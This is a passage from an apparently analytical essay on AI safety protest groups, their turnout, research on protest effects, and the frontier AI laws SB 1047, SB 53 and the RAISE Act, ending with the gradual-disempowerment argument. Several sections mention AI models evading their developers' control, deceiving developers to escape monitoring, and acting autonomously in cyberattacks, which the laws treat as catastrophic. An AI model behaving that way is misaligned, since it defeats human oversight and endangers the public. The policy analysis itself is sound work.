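- it has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

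GPT-4 scored about 86% on that exam in 2023, and by late 2026 the leading companies' models were far beyond it. The demand not to build the next generation of models has therefore become one to stop making anything like the current products.

The proposal would do less about gradual disempowerment. The agency would test models for dangerous capabilities, but a model could pass every test and still replace an accounting department. The requirement for democratic control is more relevant, but it is meant to address a superintelligence controlled by one company or country. In the proposal, PauseAI mentions economic harm only in passing, suggesting that a ban on training with copyrighted material would slow growing inequality as well as AI progress.

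### Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

People often confuse PauseAI with Stop AI, a group based in Oakland, California. Stop AI formed in 2024 and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. They have also used the courtroom for publicity. In November 2025, during a trial of several members, the public defender's office had a subpoena delivered to Sam Altman while he was on stage at a public event. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports, however, that PauseAI does not let its members do anything illegal. Both groups condemned violence in late 2025, when fears about a former Stop AI leader led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices.

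Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand. In March 2026, according to *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026), the group asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit publicly to stop developing more advanced systems if all the other leading labs did too. A chief executive could make that commitment in one sentence, and the usual objection that a company that stops alone only falls behind doesn't apply to it. One of the group's organizers, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for a week in 2025. He told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying."

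### The protests and their turnout

PauseAI first grew by spreading to more countries. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven locations across six countries for October 2023. *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) counted thirteen countries the following May, just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. The crowds stayed small. Miller writes that the British chapter had never drawn 50 people when he began organizing nearly full-time in 2025.

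Protests drew larger and more varied crowds in 2026. In February, PauseAI organized a march through London's King's Cross district with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly against AI's present harms. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) describes academics and former AI lab employees among the marchers in San Francisco in March. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) shows banners from both PauseAI and Stop the AI Race at a July march.

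Two protests took place in mid-September. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK (*'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). Stop the AI Race chose the last day of Dreamforce, a large software conference, for its protest in San Francisco, Barmann reported beforehand (*Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026). Torrez confirms that protesters came but gives no count (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

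Estimates of the crowd size at the London march of November 21, 2026 differ. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language Anadolu Agency report by a journalist who interviewed marchers, puts it in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. Mills writes for a small AI news site and does not explain where the number came from, so the evidence supports only "hundreds, possibly 1,000."

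| Date | Place | Organizers | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19–22, 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | A summit on pausing AI | No figure |
| May 23, 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | PauseAI | A summit on pausing AI | 5 |
| October 21, 2023 | Seven locations, six countries | PauseAI and allies | A pause on dangerous AI development | No figure |
| February 12, 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI and No AGI | A pause; no military use | No figure |
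| May 13, 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | A pause, ahead of the Seoul summit | No figure |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | That the company keep its safety promises | A few dozen, according to Transformer; about 75, according to a reader of Miller's post |
| Late February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | That AI chief executives publicly back a pause | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, according to Pull the Plug |
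| March 21, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A pause by each lab if the others pause | Nearly 200, according to Tech Newsday |
| July 11, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Several groups | An end to the AI race | Hundreds, according to Hunter |
| Mid-September 2026 | Downing Street, London | AI safety campaigners | Stronger safeguards for advanced AI | No figure |
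| September 17, 2026 | Dreamforce, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | No figure |
| November 21, 2026 | Central London | PauseAI UK | A moratorium on advanced AI | Hundreds, according to Anadolu Agency; about 1,000, according to Mills |
| December 5, 2026 | BBC headquarters to Downing Street, London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | State controls on AI and data centers | Hundreds, according to Mills |

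Miller estimates that attendance at the British chapter's protests has doubled about every seven months, and calls the growth "(very) roughly exponential." The reader who gave the figure of 75 objected that half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug, which left about 150 for PauseAI. Miller accepted much of this but thought 150 was too low, because many people had come for both groups.

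The November march is a rough test of the trend. If attendance doubled every seven months, a crowd of 300 in February would grow to about 730 by November, and a crowd of 150 would grow to about 370. Either estimate of the November crowd is compatible with continued growth. But even from 1,000 people, reaching a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at that rate.

### What the protesters warn about

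PauseAI's written material is mostly about extinction, and the index of its website makes that emphasis clear to visitors. Six pages there have a title or one-line summary about extinction, existential risk or an AI takeover, while one covers cybersecurity and another the environment. None of the titles or summaries mentions lost jobs, concentrated corporate power or gradual disempowerment. This is a crude measure, since a general page such as "Risks of artificial intelligence" can cover several harms, and its summary does mention a threat to democracy.

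An undated PauseAI leaflet has an even narrower focus. To explain how an AI without a body could hurt anyone, it gives the examples of a designed pandemic virus, hacked pipelines and water systems, and armed drones. These are all acute catastrophes, and the leaflet does not discuss work or people gradually losing influence.

The speeches at the February march covered more than existential risk. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and that one of them also warned about autonomous weapons. Speakers from outside PauseAI talked about other effects of AI, and one academic who had won a lawsuit against Apple spoke almost entirely about corporate power. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. A picture-book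 illustrator had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything." At PauseAI's own march in November, the people Anadolu Agency interviewed talked about superintelligence, extinction and humanity losing control.

PauseAI UK has a deliberate policy on jobs. Miller writes that many people find automation easier to grasp than extinction and more motivating. He considers automation important in itself and "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction." He presents the risks as a single spectrum that society moves along as AI grows more powerful. On this view, job losses are an early stage of a process that ends in a sudden disaster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of work can itself lead to a permanent loss of power, without a sudden disaster.

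At least one person close to PauseAI makes the gradual disempowerment argument. *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, published by People's World, describes David Krueger as a PauseAI researcher and quotes him on the "gradual disempowerment" of workers, including chief executives who must defer to AI or lose their jobs to it. He said, "Labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power."

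### How a protest can change policy

Street protest can affect lawmaking in at least four ways. It can get an issue into the news, show legislators that some voters care enough to turn up, and recruit people who go on to do less visible work. A disruptive group can also make a moderate one look reasonable by comparison, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect.

The effect of protests is hard to measure because they are largest where people already agree with them. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues got around this by comparing places with and without rain on April 15, 2009. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that day, and rain kept people at home in some places for reasons unrelated to politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterward, Republicans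 won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) covers Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Nonviolent protests influenced news coverage and speeches in Congress most when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Wasow estimates that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968.

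For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a demonstration. The crowd's size and unity had the most effect on what the politicians thought and intended to do. For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the radical flank effect on 2,772 people. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but not when the other group only had a radical agenda.

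The AI protests meet few of the conditions in these studies. They are nonviolent, which Wasow's results favor, but they face little repression. Mills reports that police had made no arrests at the December march by mid-afternoon. Several hundred thousand people attended the Tea Party rallies, which were spread across most of the country, so many members of Congress had one in their district. The largest AI march had perhaps 1,000 people in one city. The February crowd was united in wanting AI to slow down, but its members gave very different reasons and did not all want the same law.

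The radical flank effect may be the easiest to achieve, since Stop AI uses radical tactics and PauseAI does not, but it depends on the public noticing both groups and telling them apart. Transformer reports an encouraging precedent from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. Insulate Britain was unpopular for blocking major roads to demand better home insulation, but the researchers credit it with raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. The same article quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who fears that protests will instead tie serious organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters."

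There is much less direct evidence on AI protests. The closest thing to a result is a change in Google DeepMind's conduct in 2025. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. PauseAI protested in June and published its politicians' letter in August, and a couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller notes the sequence without claiming that his group caused the change. If pressure did matter, the letter and the accompanying article in *TIME* may well have had more effect than the protest, which drew a few dozen people.

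### A date, a target and a demand

Organizers of a street protest have to choose a date, a target and a demand. A set date brings out people who would otherwise stay home. The target has to be someone who can act on the demand, preferably with a building to protest outside and a press office. The demand lets everyone, including the protesters, judge whether the protest succeeded.

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race have mostly timed their protests to coincide with summits and conferences, and have targeted the companies' offices. Miller expects PauseAI UK to grow mainly because of AI progress, but both routes to success he describes also include a disaster. In one, 10,000 trained volunteers lobby every member of Parliament, and after a "warning shot," meaning an AI accident or attack short of extinction, they press every newspaper to mention a global pause. In the other, a "significant, but not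 existential, AI catastrophe" brings a million people to Westminster. The reader who questioned the turnout figures gave the second route about a 0.5% chance of working. He multiplied a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling by a 10% chance of a large enough catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller put the chance of a catastrophe at about 30% and thought the government would be fairly likely to respond to one.

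Gradual disempowerment offers no such moment. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a member of Social Change Lab, lists five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. The article treats gradual change as an obstacle to grievances, because factories do not automate overnight and people get used to inequality. Its only economic example of a trigger event is a crisis "caused by sudden mass unemployment," which would be the fast version of the harm. Miller expects the movement to grow as AI visibly improves and more people become alarmed, but in a slow transition people may adjust to each step before the next.

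Parts of the process do have dates, though. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike after their contracts expired, partly over AI. Their unions demanded that the studios limit AI-written scripts and digital replicas of performers, and both unions won contract terms on AI. They were resisting a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, the replacement of people whose work gives them bargaining power. They could resist because they still had that power and an organization to use it. Most people whose jobs AI may change have no union and no contract about to expire.

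Protesters would have a harder time finding a target for gradual disempowerment as a whole, because thousands of employers and government offices decide separately to hand work to AI. Many of them would not understand why anyone was protesting outside. The AI companies are a reasonable substitute because they sell the systems, but PauseAI's demand, like the 2023 pause letter, would leave existing models in use. PauseAI would find it difficult to change that demand because it is in the organization's name. Miller considers this an advantage, because the name commits PauseAI to a strong stance when it might be tempted to weaken its message.

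Pull the Plug's demand better fits the problem of gradual disempowerment. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to deliberate, to have legal power to decide how AI develops. That would give people back some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, whether or not a disaster ever happens. The group's call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists surveillance, misinformation, data centers and undemocratic control by technology companies, and does not mention extinction. Transformer doubts that assemblies would get far, since climate campaigners have long asked for them with little success and Britain had not yet passed even basic AI regulation.

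## SB 1047 and the laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

AI safety groups have come closest to securing an official remedy in state legislatures, beginning with California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that help write a bill and lobby for it) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but California and New York have since passed weaker laws on the same subject. The bill and the later laws each define the harm that AI developers have to guard against, and those definitions determine whether a slow harm can count.

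### What SB 1047 required

The bill would have applied to very few models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A fine-tuned, or further trained, version of a covered model also counted if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

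SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous capabilities. They would have to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and other sensitive details, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing a model, they would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," and they could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

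The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. This penalty applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also order a developer to comply.

"Critical harm" covered four kinds of harm that a covered model caused or materially enabled:

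- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
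- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties." The last item was a catch-all, and no later version of these laws has one.

### The campaign for and against the bill

The leading companies disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that Congress should regulate the most powerful models and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic withheld its support until legislators amended the bill, then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, said that California should probably pass it.

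The bill divided people who usually agree. Hinton, Bengio and Russell wrote in support, and so did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, Ghaffary (2024) noted that national figures had both criticized and praised the bill while it was still before the state legislature.

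Both sides commissioned polls, and the wording strongly affected the results. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, told Californians in July 2024 that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those respondents, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce told its respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars if they did not obey state bureaucrats. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

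The Chamber's question was more misleading, because a small startup could not afford to train a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz told developers who spent less than the threshold that the law did not apply to them "at all," apart from some whistleblower protections. But the institute's question described the bill much as its sponsors would have. Most respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047 before a pollster described it, so the two results are better evidence of which descriptions people like than of how many voters cared about the bill.

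Legislators narrowed the bill several times. In an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the definition of a covered model had no $100 million test and could cover models below the 10^26 threshold. That summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption for developers who certified that their models were not dangerous, and adding outside audits. In August, partly in response to Anthropic, Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," a familiar standard in negligence law.

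The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 32 to 1 in May, according to the website California Compute. The Assembly passed the amended bill 41 to 9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate approved the changes the next day.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He added that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical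 study of where AI was heading.

CalChamber (2024), a business lobby, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as a global hub at risk. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide and promised to keep working on legislation.

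Newsom's point about critical decisions could have led toward a law that covers slow harms. A rule about how employers, hospitals and agencies use AI would address gradual disempowerment much more directly than a rule about weapons. He listed "disruptions in the workforce" among the current risks that other bills on his desk addressed. The law he signed a year later moved away from slow harms. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

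### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, including Li, to advise on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, tried to put those recommendations into law. Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. The Senate gave final approval on September 13, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, a year after the veto.

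SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model or require outside audits. In its analysis of a mid-2025 draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted another retreat, which was that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down but would not need to have that ability.

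New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Opponents again said that startups would suffer. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary in favor of the bill, replied that none of the 9,000 startups they had mentioned would have to do anything.

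Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. She signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would soon amend it, as New York governors can do. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a near stalemate in which legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before accepting it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

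The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and drops the ban on risky deployment. The penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Unlike California's law, it also created a small office, within the Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and will be funded by developers' fees.

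### The harm thresholds compared

| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Must a single incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties," with no number | At least $500 million | No |
| SB 53 (signed September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes: "arising from a single incident" |
| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property" | No |
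| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes: "arising from a single incident" |

The definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require both harm on that scale and one of three kinds of conduct by the model. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Some summaries don't make this clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

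The RAISE Act as first signed covered harm caused by either a weapon of the same types or an act by an AI model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person committed it. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's part in it was substantial and the harm was foreseeable and preventable.

### Three cases

The three cases below are invented. For each, assume that the models involved are large enough for every law to cover them.

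Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid cuts off electricity to a large region for a week in winter, kills or seriously injures 150 people, and does $2 billion in physical damage. This would pass every numerical threshold, and it would count under all four definitions if an AI agent planned and carried out the attack without human direction.

Even for sudden disasters, the current laws cover less than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 covered a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, unless the hackers could have found the same information elsewhere. The later laws would not count an attack that human hackers carried out by following a model's instructions. They treat expert help as catastrophic only for weapons of mass destruction, and they count cyberattacks only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacker who launched an agent and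 then just watched was providing that oversight.

**Hiring that dries up.** Over six years, employers in one occupation stop recruiting beginners because AI does the work that beginners used to do. Nobody loses a job, but young people who would have earned $5 billion in that occupation earn much less elsewhere. (Some researchers already see signs of this in US hiring data.)

This loss is more than twice the damage from the grid attack, but it doesn't count under any of the definitions. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude it because no single incident caused it, and a wage that nobody offered is hard to describe as property. The RAISE Act as first signed had no single-incident rule and used a broader phrase, "rights in money," but an applicant has no right to a job that was never advertised. That version also required a weapon or conduct that would be criminal, and declining to hire someone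 because software is cheaper is legal. Only the catch-all in SB 1047 could have covered the loss, but it was limited to grave harms to "public safety and security," and a court would probably have found that lost careers didn't qualify.

State agencies start using AI to recommend who should receive disability benefits, which families to investigate and which prisoners to parole. The recommendations are mostly good. Officials still sign each decision, but within a few years they stop reading the files, and the staff who could decide cases without AI retire. Some people wrongly lose their benefits, and a few of them die.

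This case comes closer to being covered, because the laws treat a lack of human oversight as a danger sign. But SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also require a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and a mistaken benefit decision is neither. The remaining category is a model "evading the control" of its user, but here the officials gave up control themselves. The single-incident rule would exclude the deaths anyway, because they come from thousands of separate decisions. If the agencies were federal, the harm would also be excluded because both laws exempt the federal government's lawful activity.

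SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act were slightly more likely to cover this case. Both allowed harms to add up over time, and both covered conduct that would be a crime of gross negligence. A prosecutor could try to argue that cutting off a sick person's benefits without checking the file was grossly negligent. That argument would be difficult, and it would matter only if there were mass casualties or enormous losses.

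| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack by an AI agent acting alone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Grid attack by hackers using a model's instructions | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Hiring that dries up | Almost certainly does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Decisions that nobody reviews | Very unlikely to count | Does not count | Very unlikely to count |

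The requirement for a weapon, a crime or an escape from control does more to exclude slow harms than the single-incident rule does. The RAISE Act as signed in December had no single-incident rule, and the hiring case still failed. Most steps in gradual disempowerment would be lawful and voluntary, so a legislator who only deleted the words "single incident" would achieve very little.

### Why legislators drew the line there

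Narrow thresholds are easier to enforce. After an attack on a grid, an attorney general can count the deaths and add up the repair costs. An attorney general trying to prove that a particular developer's model caused a fall in hiring would have to separate its effect from those of interest rates, outsourcing and rival models, and would probably lose. Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can check. SB 1047's catch-all would have been hard to enforce and would have given companies little advance guidance.

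A focus on catastrophic harms also makes it easier to build a coalition. Few legislators want to defend a company's freedom to help with a biological weapon. A bill about jobs would involve every employer that uses AI and raise arguments about taxes, trade and unions. Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence. Companies already test whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will cause an agency's staff to forget how to do their work.

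These are good reasons for a first law to be narrow, but they give less support for treating it as sufficient, because its definition of catastrophe also determines which complaints an official can act on. Suppose an AI product quietly costs 20 million people $100 each. The total loss of $2 billion is twice SB 53's threshold, yet it wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the law. Olson would expect these people to stay silent, and the new laws give them no office to complain to.

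Other laws can address parts of the problem. Discrimination law applies to hiring software, and people can appeal against benefit decisions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, regulating AI in important decisions about jobs, housing and public services, though it was aimed at discrimination and not the loss of human judgment. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Laws about how people use AI draw more opposition than laws about catastrophes, and Colorado's experience suggests that they are harder to keep.

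SB 53 has one provision about who has access to AI. It sets up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with three seats reserved for labor organizations. That could spread control of AI a little more widely, but the provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In both California and New York, members of the public as well as developers can report a critical safety incident, but the definition of an incident again requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk. The official form must also include the date of the incident, so someone who wanted to report that an agency had gradually stopped reviewing its decisions would have no date to enter. Officials must review reports from developers, but "may" choose whether to review reports from the public.

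Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, even if no one is injured, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports could give an early sign that people were losing control of AI systems. The requirement wouldn't cover people's reliance on AI that works as designed.

Outside groups will also see very little of what developers report. Both states exempt the reports from public-records law, and the public will get only anonymized annual totals. SB 53 does help these groups by requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks, but it lets only officials see the incident reports.

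New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, is the best opportunity to address slow harms. The new office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and it can recommend changes to the law. An interested official could use the report to track how much companies and agencies depend on AI, a modest form of police-patrol oversight. Every year, California's technology department will also review definitions in its state's law, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk.

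SB 53's whistleblower rules are narrower still, protecting only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A saleswoman who noticed that her customers had stopped checking the AI's work would not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported something illegal. SB 1047 would have covered all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. They could have reported a dangerous model even if nobody had broken a law. Neither version of the RAISE Act has a whistleblower section.

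The California attorney general's actions against OpenAI show the sort of AI case that gets an official's attention, one that begins with identifiable incidents and a company to sue. In late September 2026, his office subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That November, he announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

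### The federal challenge to state laws

The federal government can override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

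None of these steps is a statute, and as of late November 2026, Congress had not preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act. States have also continued to legislate. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed their own bill on the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The leading bill comes from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside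 audits and incident reporting. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI policy group, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. That version will have a better chance in the House after Democrats take control in January.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to block future laws against slow harms, because states could still regulate the people and organizations that use AI, as a law about hiring or unreviewed decisions would. The Federal Trade Commission's theory is a bigger threat to such a law because it is aimed at statutes like Colorado's. EPIC argues that the commission has no power to preempt state law, and no court has yet decided the question.

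### The sponsors' standing with legislators

The sponsors won over legislators but fared badly with governors. SB 1047 passed both houses by large margins on their first attempt, despite opposition from some of the world's richest companies and senior members of its author's own party. SB 53 then passed easily, and New York's legislature approved a stronger version of the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul intervened. Companies that had lost in the legislature needed to persuade only the governor, and in both states the governor made the law much weaker than the one legislators had been willing to pass.

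Legislators may have trusted the groups less than the votes suggest. Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in California's Senate, so a 29–8 vote for a Democrat's bill is close to what party loyalty alone would produce. Wiener and the sponsors of the RAISE Act were also sympathetic from the start, like the legislators in Hall and Miler's study. Still, the legislation needed people to supply the text, answer the companies' objections and try again after a veto. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors tried again, and legislators worked with them again.

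All of this advocacy was for bills about acute catastrophes. The groups did not ask legislators to act on gradual harms such as lost careers or unread case files, so the votes don't show whether legislators would have believed warnings about them. Senator Blumenthal's 2023 remark that jobs were his "biggest nightmare" suggests that some might have. But a sympathetic legislator would want a definition of the harm that an attorney general could apply, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has one that the groups could adapt.

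## The argument for gradual disempowerment, 2025

Legislators need an account of how a slow harm would happen before they can define it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. In the first of his two scenarios, people lose control because AI becomes very good at achieving whatever they can measure. He thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators, was probably wrong.

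Trial and error works well when results come quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use that method to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result would show whether the help had worked. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and ones that are hard to measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and people can grow richer on paper while losing real control over resources.

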